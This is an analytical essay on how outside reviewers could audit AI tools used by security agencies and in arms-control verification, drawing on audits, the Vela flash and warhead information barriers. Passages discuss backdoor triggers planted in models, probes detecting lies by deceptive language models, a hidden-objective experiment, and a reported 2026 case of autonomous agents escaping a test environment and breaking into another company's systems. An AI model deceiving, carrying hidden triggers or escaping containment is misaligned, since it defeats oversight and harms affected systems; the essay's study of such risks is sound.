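Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found only 58 that examined how a model interacts with other components, its surroundings or other systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised a method instead of applying an existing one. About a third concerned health care, and about two documents concerned face recognition. The auditors also tended not to be the independent, external reviewers traditionally expected, so a contractor's claim that its system has been audited is not reassuring by itself.

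The search covered only published work in English and ended in November 2024, so it misses two years of a fast-growing field. A security agency may have had excellent audits that nobody outside it has seen, but a firm auditing a satellite search tool now would have few published examples to follow.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into their procurement rules, with especially strong requirements in fields such as defence. These audits would be useful as a first filter. For instance, an agency could refuse to build on a model if its developer couldn't show who had access to it during training, since tampering at that stage would be very hard to find later. The agency would still have to test the finished tool with its own data and staff. A defence ministry that accepted the supplier's certificate instead would make the mistake the plan warns against.

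### The auditors in the White House Accord

Private audits became a political commitment in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text describes four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking or other unintended access to computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

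The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So an auditor may start work before the company has decided what its controls should achieve.

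Each company hires its own auditor and, as far as the published commitments show, presumably pays for the audit. The signatories have no common audit standard yet, but they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the audits have no completion date. A company that misses a deadline faces no clear penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

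Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule requiring accreditation. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another professional auditor makes a similar case and acknowledges that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The gap they describe is still real, since the accord does not clearly rule out Desai's example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and later certifies them.

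She also distinguishes between technical evaluators, who know how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to check controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. A review of a security tool would also need subject experts, whom commercial audit firms have had little reason to employ.

Political trust is a separate difficulty. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Such ties don't make a measured error rate wrong, but they could give an agency an excuse to ignore a bad result or to choose a reviewer whose politics it prefers. Even a trusted auditor may struggle to keep up, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating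 them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

The accord covers what the companies do with their models, but it doesn't require outside audits of how analysts or commanders in government agencies use them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines. He is therefore pressing six companies to hire outside auditors, although the American intelligence agencies he coordinates face no such requirement under the accord.

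### Could a private firm audit an agency?

Financial audits of the Pentagon offer a precedent. Private firms audit the books of many parts of the department, and under federal law its inspector general decides whether to bring in an outside firm, so the unit under audit does not choose its own auditor. Since the first full audit in 2018, several of these firms have reported year after year that they could not vouch for the accounts. Private auditors with security clearances can evidently work inside a secretive department and report unfavorable findings about it.

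An inspector general could hire an AI testing firm on the same terms, and would then have the technical staff that most watchdogs lack. The firm would use the inspector general's right of access instead of negotiating its own. But a firm reviewing a targeting tool would have to invent much of its procedure, whereas accountants follow standards that their profession has refined for decades. A firm that hopes to sell AI services to the same department has a conflict of interest, and because few firms are qualified, one without a conflict may be hard to find. The arrangement would also be vulnerable because a president can dismiss the inspector general.

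### Scientists on call

JASON is the best-known American group of independent scientists who advise on secret matters. Physicists founded it around 1960, and it later added scientists from fields such as biology and computer science. It has usually had a few dozen members, most of them university professors with high-level clearances. They do most of their work in California during a summer session of several weeks. Government sponsors, mainly in defence, energy and intelligence, pay for individual studies through a contract with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

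JASON's existing members choose the new ones, and they have defended this practice. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted JASON to accept members the agency had chosen. JASON refused, DARPA ended its support, and another Pentagon office took over funding it. JASON therefore does well on independence of appointment but less well on the other conditions, because the sponsor frames the question, supplies the classified evidence, pays for the study and normally decides whether the public may read it.

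JASON has done work similar to an AI review. In 2006 it examined research by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories on how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons, and agreed that most of the weapons' plutonium cores would last at least a century. The evidence was secret, but the conclusion became public and influenced a debate about whether to build a new factory. In a 2017 study of AI for the Pentagon, JASON warned that deep learning was weak on qualities such as reliability and accountability, and doubted that the usual methods of verifying software would work on it.

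JASON's funding is insecure. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end the group's contract, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in to keep it going. JASON was still producing studies in 2023, including one on research security for the National Science Foundation. An agency that wanted its help in late 2026 would first have to find out whether JASON has a current contract and which office controls it. Even with a secure contract, a group that meets each summer is better suited to examining a tool's design and test methods than to keeping up with the tool's updates.

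### The flash in the South Atlantic

The most instructive case of outside scientists reviewing a security alert predates the tools discussed here. Starting in 1963, the United States launched Vela satellites to watch for secret nuclear tests. Their optical sensors, called bhangmeters, were designed to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The explosion first produces a very short, bright pulse. The shock wave then becomes opaque and hides the fireball until the wave expands and cools enough to turn transparent again, which produces a second, longer pulse. Very few other things produce light with this timing.

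Shortly before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded such a pattern. It could have come from anywhere in a huge area that included the South Atlantic, the southern Indian Ocean and the southern tip of Africa. If it was an explosion, it was a small one, of up to about three kilotons. The satellite was ten years old, and the sensor that might have picked up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse no longer worked.

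Intelligence analysts at first thought the satellite had very likely detected a nuclear test. The main suspects were South Africa and Israel, and either answer would have been painful for President Jimmy Carter, who had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority and had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. His science adviser, Frank Press, convened a panel of nine outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an MIT electrical engineer who had once run the Pentagon's research agency. The members included the Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Press asked them to consider whether the satellite had malfunctioned, whether something natural could explain the signal, and whether any other data supported a test.

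The panel focused on a discrepancy between the readings of the satellite's two bhangmeters, which differed in sensitivity. If both had detected the same distant explosion, the ratio between their readings should have stayed within a known range, but during the second pulse it didn't. The members thought this pointed to a light source close to the satellite, perhaps sunlight glinting off debris that a tiny meteoroid had knocked loose. They also knew that Vela satellites had recorded many unexplained flashes over the years. In May 1980 they concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, although they could not rule one out.

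Many government experts disagreed. Scientists at Los Alamos, which had helped develop the satellites' instruments, and analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the light pattern fitted an explosion. Critics of the meteoroid theory objected that debris would have had to match the timing and shape of both pulses by chance. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sound recordings and traced a signal to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. It completed its long report after the panel had finished, and most of it is still secret. The radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had also detected an unusual ripple in the upper atmosphere. However, American aircraft had searched for radioactive debris and found none.

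People who believed the flash was a nuclear test could also point to the detector's record. Vela satellites had reported 41 earlier double flashes that proved to be nuclear explosions, with no known false alarm of this type. But under the formula used for the Euratom tool, 41 correct alerts and no wrong ones still give a 95 percent upper bound of 7 percent on the share of false alerts. The bound also assumes that the alerts are comparable, and an ageing satellite may have become less reliable.

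Later evidence supports the panel's critics. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980, three months before the panel reported, that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright published an analysis in *Science & Global Security* of the underwater sound data and measurements of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep from late 1979. They concluded that both were evidence of a nuclear explosion. Many specialists now agree and usually attribute it to Israel, but Israel has never acknowledged a test and the American government has never publicly settled the matter.

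The limits of the exercise explain the panel's conclusion better than the White House's preferences do. The conclusion was convenient for the White House, but the panel's members were eminent people with little to gain from it, and the discrepancy they found was real. Press had asked for a technical judgement about the signal, so the members did not weigh what spies or diplomats knew about Israeli and South African intentions. They also reported before the navy's laboratory had finished. The laboratories that disagreed with them had their own reasons to defend instruments they had helped to build.

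The panel's main difficulty was that it had to judge one event that nobody could repeat. Outside scientists can determine whether a sensor was working, whether a rival explanation is physically possible and which measurement would decide between two theories, but they cannot supply a measurement that nobody took. A panel reviewing an AI tool could avoid this problem by asking for the tool to be run again on known or staged cases until the error rate was clear. But if it had to decide whether one site the tool had flagged in a satellite image was a secret weapons plant, it would face the same difficulty as Ruina's panel. The best it could then do for officials would be to publish the probability it assigned, the evidence it had not seen and the reasons other experts disagreed.

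## How could another state trust the review?

The Vela panel had to satisfy only the American government. In arms control, the inspected state must also be able to accept a finding against it, or at least find it hard to dismiss in front of other governments. If the finding rests partly on an AI tool, that state has no reason to trust the tool's owner, and a reviewer the owner picked and vetted will do little to reassure it.

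The IAEA ran into this problem in 2025, when people claimed that an AI platform was behind its conclusions on Iran. Rafael Grossi, the director general, denied that the agency blindly followed "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi*, an automated summary of a filmed meeting. He described AI as a way to filter and order scientific papers, industrial data and other open information. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* quotes him saying "our findings are made by human inspectors". Even if that is true, a government that distrusts the agency is unlikely to take its word for how it uses software.

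### How rivals came to share a detector

Arms control inspectors have faced similar distrust over radiation detectors. A detector good enough to recognise a warhead can also reveal how the warhead is built, so the state that owns the warhead (the host) won't let a foreign inspector read the raw data. The inspector, in turn, has little reason to trust the readings from a sealed detector that the host has had in its possession.

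*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines two checks. In certification, the host confirms that the device is safe near nuclear weapons and neither stores nor transmits secrets. In authentication, the inspector confirms that the device works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. An information barrier sits between the detector and the inspector. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes such a barrier as technology and procedures that withhold classified data while supporting an accurate check of the host's declaration. Typically the device analyses its measurement internally and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

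Certification makes authentication harder because the host must handle the device and could tamper with it. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle it for up to eight hours while the inspectors watched, and stored it between uses. The treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Vavrek and colleagues regard authenticating anything more complicated as an open problem.

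Designers have tried making the devices simpler or dividing control over them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a barrier that uses analogue electronics because nobody can completely inspect the microscopic circuits of a modern digital chip. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host provides the hardware that handles the secret data, and the firmware comes separately.

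### The bomb that Torland dismantled

Britain and Norway rehearsed a full inspection in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles to avoid spreading weapons knowledge, so Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. Torland had announced that it would dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to verify the work on one. The bomb was a mock-up with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

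Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe the information barrier they designed for the exercise. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compared them with those of the declared material. The unit showed green if enough of the material was present and red if not, then deleted the data. The designers built the barrier from modules of ordinary commercial parts, so inspectors could ask the host to replace a module and then take the old one away to examine.

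The inspectors used the device four times and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process, but they couldn't confirm that it had been an Odin bomb to begin with. The two governments call this the "initialisation problem" and had not solved it. The teams also only acted out certification and authentication, and the host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area. The exercise is therefore good evidence that two states can agree on a procedure, but it provides little evidence about whether an inspector can trust a device the host supplied.

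A second exercise, in December 2010, went less smoothly. Norway sent inspectors to a real site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts had instructions to put security first. The hosts wouldn't discuss how the weapon container was built, so the Norwegians couldn't judge whether somebody could fool the detector, and they left without a workable inspection plan. Authentication also caused friction in an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011. The monitoring side had not expected to have to justify the checks it wanted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

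In 2012 the partners tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. By 2015 it could determine from gamma rays, in a laboratory, only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The team had written the device's software in both a high-level language and low-level code to learn which would be easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still describes the device as a research tool, after eight years of work by two friendly governments.

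The 2015 paper also distinguishes trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Verification has to produce confidence however little the parties trust each other. The paper warns that inspectors who know their hosts well may confuse the two.

### What carries over to a trained model

Suppose that one state uses an AI tool to search satellite images of another for undeclared nuclear plants. The warhead inspectors had to worry about a false green light. Here the inspected state has to worry about a false red one, so it needs to authenticate the tool as well. The two sides could adapt the procedure for detectors like this:

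1. They agree on what the tool should find, the score at which it flags a site, and which results each side will see.
2. The owner fixes one version of the model. Both sides record its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters even one number in it. A custodian acceptable to both keeps a sealed copy.
3. Only then do they assemble the test cases, so the owner can't tune the model to them. The inspecting side contributes known plants, the inspected state contributes harmless sites that it expects to confuse the tool, and a random draw supplies the rest.
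4. The custodian runs the test while both sides watch. An information barrier shows the numbers of misses and false alarms without revealing the model or any secret images.
5. If the tool later flags a real site, the custodian runs the sealed copy on the same image. A different result means that somebody has changed the model, the software or the image.

Warhead researchers have also used random selection to prevent cheating. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could get a genuine warhead for comparison by arriving unannounced at a random launch site and choosing one from a missile on active duty.

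The inspected state would care most about false alarms, which are easier to measure than misses. If the tool flags none of 3,000 randomly drawn harmless sites, the formula used for the Euratom video tool puts the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent. At that rate, a search of 10,000 sites could still produce about ten false flags, so a flag from even a well-tested tool is only a reason to look further.

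Repeating a result is easier with a model than with a detector. Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same source differ slightly, and Vavrek and colleagues had to compare them statistically. A fixed model can give the same answer every time if the software and hardware are also fixed. But a hash of the model file reveals changes only to that file, so the custodian would have to seal the whole computer. In one of the Vavrek team's demonstrations, the attackers left the measurement program alone and replaced functions in a software library it relied on, which a check of the program's own code would have missed.

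### What doesn't carry over

Plutonium emits gamma rays at the same energies in every country, so a suspicious state can check the measurement in its own laboratory. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. They write mainly about AI in weapons and command systems, but their point also applies to a search tool that scores how closely buildings resemble enrichment plants. The model learned to score buildings from examples that people chose and labelled, so a state that disputes the labels can dispute any of the scores.

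A model may also contain a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes it behave differently than it did in tests. An owner could train a model to ignore any site with a certain marking on the roof, then tell an ally about the marking. Radiation detectors have a similar weakness. Vavrek and colleagues wrote code that counts a tenth of the gamma rays twice, but only during inspection hours, so a host could remove a tenth of a warhead's material and still pass. Their defence is to run the device through a secret series of random settings before the host receives it, repeat the series afterwards and compare the results.

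This works because the inspector starts with a clean device that has few settings. If the owner built the trigger into a model from the start, there is no clean version to compare it with, and the number of possible images is practically unlimited. If the trigger appears in one image in a million, a test on 3,000 random images has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a trigger that nobody could feasibly find just by running the model. Training the model jointly would help, since both sides could check the data and repeat the training. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend joint design of detectors for much the same reason.

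A search tool may also need retraining as building methods and satellites change, whereas a detector can stay the same for years. Each new version of the tool needs a new seal and a new joint test, so the parties might allow one update a year to the official tool and use newer versions only to decide where to look.

Letting the inspected state study the tool closely is also risky. If that state had its own copy, it could try out camouflage until it found something that worked. The custodian would have to limit how often each side can run the model, and the inspected state would have to settle for watching a test it helped design.

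### The IAEA leaves conclusions to people

These problems matter less if no accusation depends on the model's answer. The IAEA took roughly this position at a workshop in Vienna in January 2025, where 30 outside experts advised its safeguards staff. The agency was already using AI to find and rank relevant open-source information and to help review surveillance footage. Parada and colleagues report that it also applies machine learning to satellite images and scientific publications when checking whether a state has declared all its nuclear activities. But in its summary of the workshop, the IAEA said that AI cannot replace its analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, and that people must keep control of both the process and the findings.

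The summary was meant to inform internal rules that the safeguards department had yet to write, and isn't itself formal policy. No published AI policy for safeguards seems to have followed by early December 2026. Grossi repeated in July that final decisions must stay with people as AI develops, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026).

This position works well for accusations. An inspector can watch the flagged footage or visit the flagged site, and the accused state then has to answer the inspector's evidence, whatever prompted the visit. It works less well when the agency concludes that nothing is wrong. If software has set aside most of the footage, the person who signs that conclusion has not seen most of the evidence behind it. The inspected state won't complain about a clean report, but its neighbours might, and they have the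 strongest interest in the tool's miss rate. Xinhua reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. That workload gives it good reason to let software do more of the sorting.

### Using AI only to ask questions

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to investigate flagged activity. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but few details have emerged.

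Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes a modest system in which software would compare member states' voluntary annual declarations with public information such as budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. It might flag, for example, a laboratory that normally publishes a lot but has stopped. A human analyst would review the flag, and the state concerned would receive the reasoning and have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, members could use the consultations the convention already provides for.

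With these steps, a false alarm might lead only to a letter and some embarrassment for the state. The larger problem is that the tool relies on public declarations, and 74 of the 113 states that submitted declarations restricted access to them, leaving only 39 sets. Most of the tool's questions would go to the states that disclose the most, which would give them a reason to disclose less.

The article suggests a one-year voluntary trial that would publish summaries but no code or models. It would track, among other things, how complete the declarations became and how many questions members raised and settled. Those figures wouldn't show how often the tool is wrong. The organisers could also publish how many flags had innocent explanations, and plant invented discrepancies in copies of old declarations to see how many the tool finds. They would have to settle who runs it, since some governments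 would resist control by one country or company.

### Who could carry out a joint review?

| Reviewer | Access | Skill | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commission of the parties | Good if each side gives what it gets | Depends on each side's own laboratories | Good while relations hold; either side can block a finding |
| International secretariat | Treaty rights at inspected sites, but none to a member's intelligence tools | Strong on inspection, short of AI specialists | Good in large treaties, but weak if it reviews its own tool |
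| Neutral third-country experts | Only what both sides agree to show | Can be chosen for the task | Good if both sides approve the names |

Rival powers have nearly always preferred to inspect each other. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties did the inspecting 95 percent of the time in two-party treaties, while treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. Inspections between rivals can also be very thorough. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored treaties from 0 to 100 on how intensively they were verified. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored 54 to 59, compared with 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since both sides could demand the same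 rigour. A state with no advanced AI laboratories would be much less able to demand that rigour from a state that has them.

A joint commission also has nobody to break a tie. The commission for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles failed to settle each side's accusations of cheating, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, partly blame the parties for not making full use of the commission. They advise governments to raise such concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, before public positions harden. That would suit a dispute over a flagged image, because the two sides could privately run the image through the system again before anyone made an accusation.

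Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that in a treaty with many members, a secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The claims about Iran show that some people will still try to dismiss them that way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more. If the secretariat uses the tool itself, it also needs reviewers from outside its inspection department.

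Outsiders can improve a review even when they see little. British participants in the warhead project found that the Norwegians challenged their long-held opinions, and both teams thought non-nuclear states would be vital to wide acceptance of any verification system. But the Norwegians' experience in 2010 shows how easily a host can leave outsiders unable to judge what they see. Outsiders would have less difficulty as custodians of a sealed model, because they can guard a file, run agreed tests and count errors without learning how a warhead is built. A UN group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification should start work in 2027, and it could draft rules for such tests before any two governments need them in a dispute.

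## What must reviewers be allowed to see?

A custodian who only counts a sealed model's errors needs to see very little, but a reviewer who has to explain them, or judge whether an agency uses the tool properly, needs to see much more. Private auditors reach higher assurance levels partly by getting more access, and each kind of access supports conclusions that the others don't.

| Access | What a reviewer cannot establish without it |
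|---|---|
| Answers to test queries | Any error rate beyond the one the agency reports |
| The model itself | Why the tool errs, and whether the answers came from the model the agency says it uses |
| Training data | Whether the model had already learned from the test cases, and whether the agency had the right to use the data |
| Operational logs | Which version produced a result, and what people did with it |
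| Real cases with known outcomes | How often the tool misses real events, as opposed to simulated ones |
| Interviews with users | Why people trust or ignore the tool, and which habits never show up in the logs |

Interviews are the easiest of these to get, but they need checking against records. In the dispute over MI5's violent agent, the British watchdog IPCO asked MI5 for documents made at the time, first at a meeting in April 2023 and again in a letter that December. According to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Office*, MI5 could not supply any, so IPCO had only MI5's false assurance that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal notes that the truth reached the High Court only because a BBC journalist produced notes and recordings of his conversations with an MI5 official. Nobody is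 likely to have recordings of an analyst using a search tool, so the tool itself has to keep logs.

Full access is of little use to reviewers if the agency never recorded the information they need, which is often the case. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and weak logging among the main obstacles to AI audits. It attributes this partly to developers, who tend to regard documentation as slow, optional work.

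### How much does each resource help?

Auditors and AI companies argue mostly about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether access deserves so much attention. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor can make, and compute, by which they mean the size of the program the auditor uses to analyse the results.

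A small neural network, called the "probe", stands in for the auditor. The researchers choose what the probe should find out about a model and how to score it. They train the probe on examples with known answers, test it on others, and repeat this for every combination of the three resources. They can also try several probe designs and keep the best score for each combination. They then draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. The auditor can trade one resource for another where a curve slopes, but more of a resource doesn't help where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

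The lowest level of access is the model's answer alone. The next level adds its raw score or, for a language model, the probabilities of its words. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations inside the network, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, on three tasks.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs.

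Another task was to detect when a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes were scored on the chance that they rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input another 0.05, for a total of about 0.7 with full access. Beyond roughly 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

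The last task, scored the same way, was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. One hidden layer added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, while a probe with no hidden layers scored 0.90 even with 3,000. Scores based only on the text of the replies varied a lot between models, from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

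These probes were trained on models instructed to deceive. When the researchers tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a harmful question, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting these other lies, perhaps because they were fitting peculiarities of the instructed lies.

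### Do the results apply to classified tools?

The fairness result probably applies best here, because a miss rate is also an average of outputs. A reviewer who can run a satellite search tool on many suitable images will learn more about its misses than one who can study the model but has only a few images. However, "data" in the study means queries, which were easy for the researchers to get. Measuring a miss rate requires cases with known outcomes, and an agency may have only five of those, no matter how many queries it allows.

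The manipulation result suggests that demonstrations can mislead reviewers. If an agency shows a reviewer only "flagged" or "not flagged", the reviewer can't tell whether each answer came from the image it is shown with. Raw scores would help a little, but letting the reviewer run the tool would be much better. The study's probe also learned from about a thousand similar models, which no reviewer of a secret tool will have.

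The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with only five numbers as input, and the data were artificial. Goyal and colleagues caution that their curves don't represent all audits. Drawing such curves requires every level of access and the right answers, so an outside reviewer can't draw them for a classified tool. A national laboratory could draw them for an unclassified stand-in, and reviewers of the real tool could use the results to decide what to ask for.

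Reviewers can already use the study when negotiating access. A reviewer who only needs to measure an error rate can reasonably give up access to the model's internals in return for more test cases. That would be a bad trade for a reviewer who suspects concealment. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only send queries did not.

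### State secrets and trade secrets

Classification protects information such as what a satellite can see or whom an agency is watching. The government imposes that secrecy and can give a reviewer access by granting a clearance. A clearance doesn't entitle the reviewer to a vendor's trade secrets, such as a model's design and training data, because those belong to the vendor.

Vendors have some reason to worry about giving reviewers access. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which outsiders used ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a copy. But vendors can also restrict a review until it establishes very little. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days in OpenAI's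 offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

A contract could put a government reviewer in a similar position. Suppose a border agency rents a face-matching model that runs on the vendor's computers. The law lets the watchdog see everything the agency holds, but the agency has only the model's outputs, a manual and some invoices. The contract might also let the vendor replace the model without keeping the old version, forbid testing by third parties, or require the vendor's consent before anyone publishes a result. The watchdog's legal rights would probably override a confidentiality clause for documents the agency holds, but the agency can't hand over documents it never received.

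An agency should settle the terms of review before it signs a contract with the vendor. The contract could give the agency's lawful reviewers access to the model and its test records, require the vendor to keep a copy of every version in use, and bar the vendor from vetoing publication. The agency should also keep its own logs. A small agency may not be able to get these terms from a large vendor, but a central purchasing office could demand them for every agency.

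### How outsiders can work with secrets

The usual solution is to bring the reviewer to the evidence. The reviewer can take a test into a secure room, run it on the agency's computers and leave with only the error counts, once an official has checked them for secrets. The review's independence depends partly on who controls the room and its equipment. In 2021 IPCO's technical panel, TAP, held several meetings over secure video links supported by Police Scotland and GCHQ, both of which IPCO oversees. There is no sign that either interfered, but a reviewer would be safer with its own facilities.

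On-site inspection lets reviewers see the tool where it is normally used, but it takes a lot of time. IPCO carried out more than 380 inspections in 2023, including 38 at intelligence agencies, according to Computer Weekly. Its contracts with panel members cover 20 days' work a year each, or 120 days in total for the six members in 2025. About a third of their time goes to inspections, which leaves about 40 days a year to cover all the bodies IPCO inspects. IPCO's inspectors spent more time than that at MI5 alone in 2019. Calder, the panel's chair, works more than her contracted days, but a testing programme should not depend on goodwill.

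A small cleared subgroup can make the most of that time. Statisticians and engineers without clearances can write the test plan and analysis software using invented data, and two or three cleared colleagues can then run the test on the real material. British courts similarly use special advocates, cleared lawyers who argue for someone in hearings that person may not attend. This arrangement can also bring evidence into the open. In *Kind v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), about the refusal of Eric Kind's clearance, the High Court agreed to secret hearings only if the government disclosed more, and several documents that were initially secret appeared in the public judgment.

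The judges also issued an open and a closed judgment on the same day. The open judgment covers most of the important points and indicates where the closed one contains further reasons. TAP likewise sends ministers classified reports and publishes unclassified versions. A technical review could follow the court's example by stating every conclusion publicly and marking those that rest partly on secret evidence. Somebody outside the agency, perhaps a judge, should confirm that the public version isn't more favourable than the secret one.

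### Who gets a clearance?

All these arrangements need reviewers with security clearances, so whoever grants clearances has some control over who reviews. Kind's case shows how an agency can influence the choice of its own overseers.

In November 2017 IPCO offered Kind the job of head of investigations, leading its inquiries into the intelligence agencies. He had been deputy director of Privacy International while it was bringing legal challenges to the government's surveillance powers. IPCO was looking for people like him because the report that led to its creation had recommended hiring from campaign groups as well as from intelligence and computer science.

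The offer depended on developed vetting, the highest level of clearance. On his form, Kind disclosed that he had spent time with Julian Assange of WikiLeaks, mostly between 2011 and 2013, and had since cut ties. He had also worked with journalists on documents from Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets. After a four-hour interview in June 2018, the vetting officer recommended clearing him. The officer noted that Kind might look like someone who would "make the perfect inside threat", but found his reasons for keeping secrets credible.

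In September MI5 wrote that it had "strong reservations". It feared that Kind might be seeking secrets in order to disclose them, that he was "insufficiently deferential to the sanctity of confidentiality", and that he might still mix with people who made accidental leaks more likely. Six days later the Home Office refused the clearance, though the vetting officer apparently never saw MI5's letter.

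A senior official then promised the Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, that she would review the whole case again. But two days earlier, her staff had written a paper that recommended going through the normal process and refusing. They predicted that "Our decision will not be received well by IPCO." They advised against granting the clearance at IPCO's own risk, partly because this might seem to undermine the Home Office's relationship with MI5. They also planned to show MI5 their questions for Kind's referees, and later the answers. The Home Office refused him again in November 2018, and the court found no record from that time of the department's reasons.

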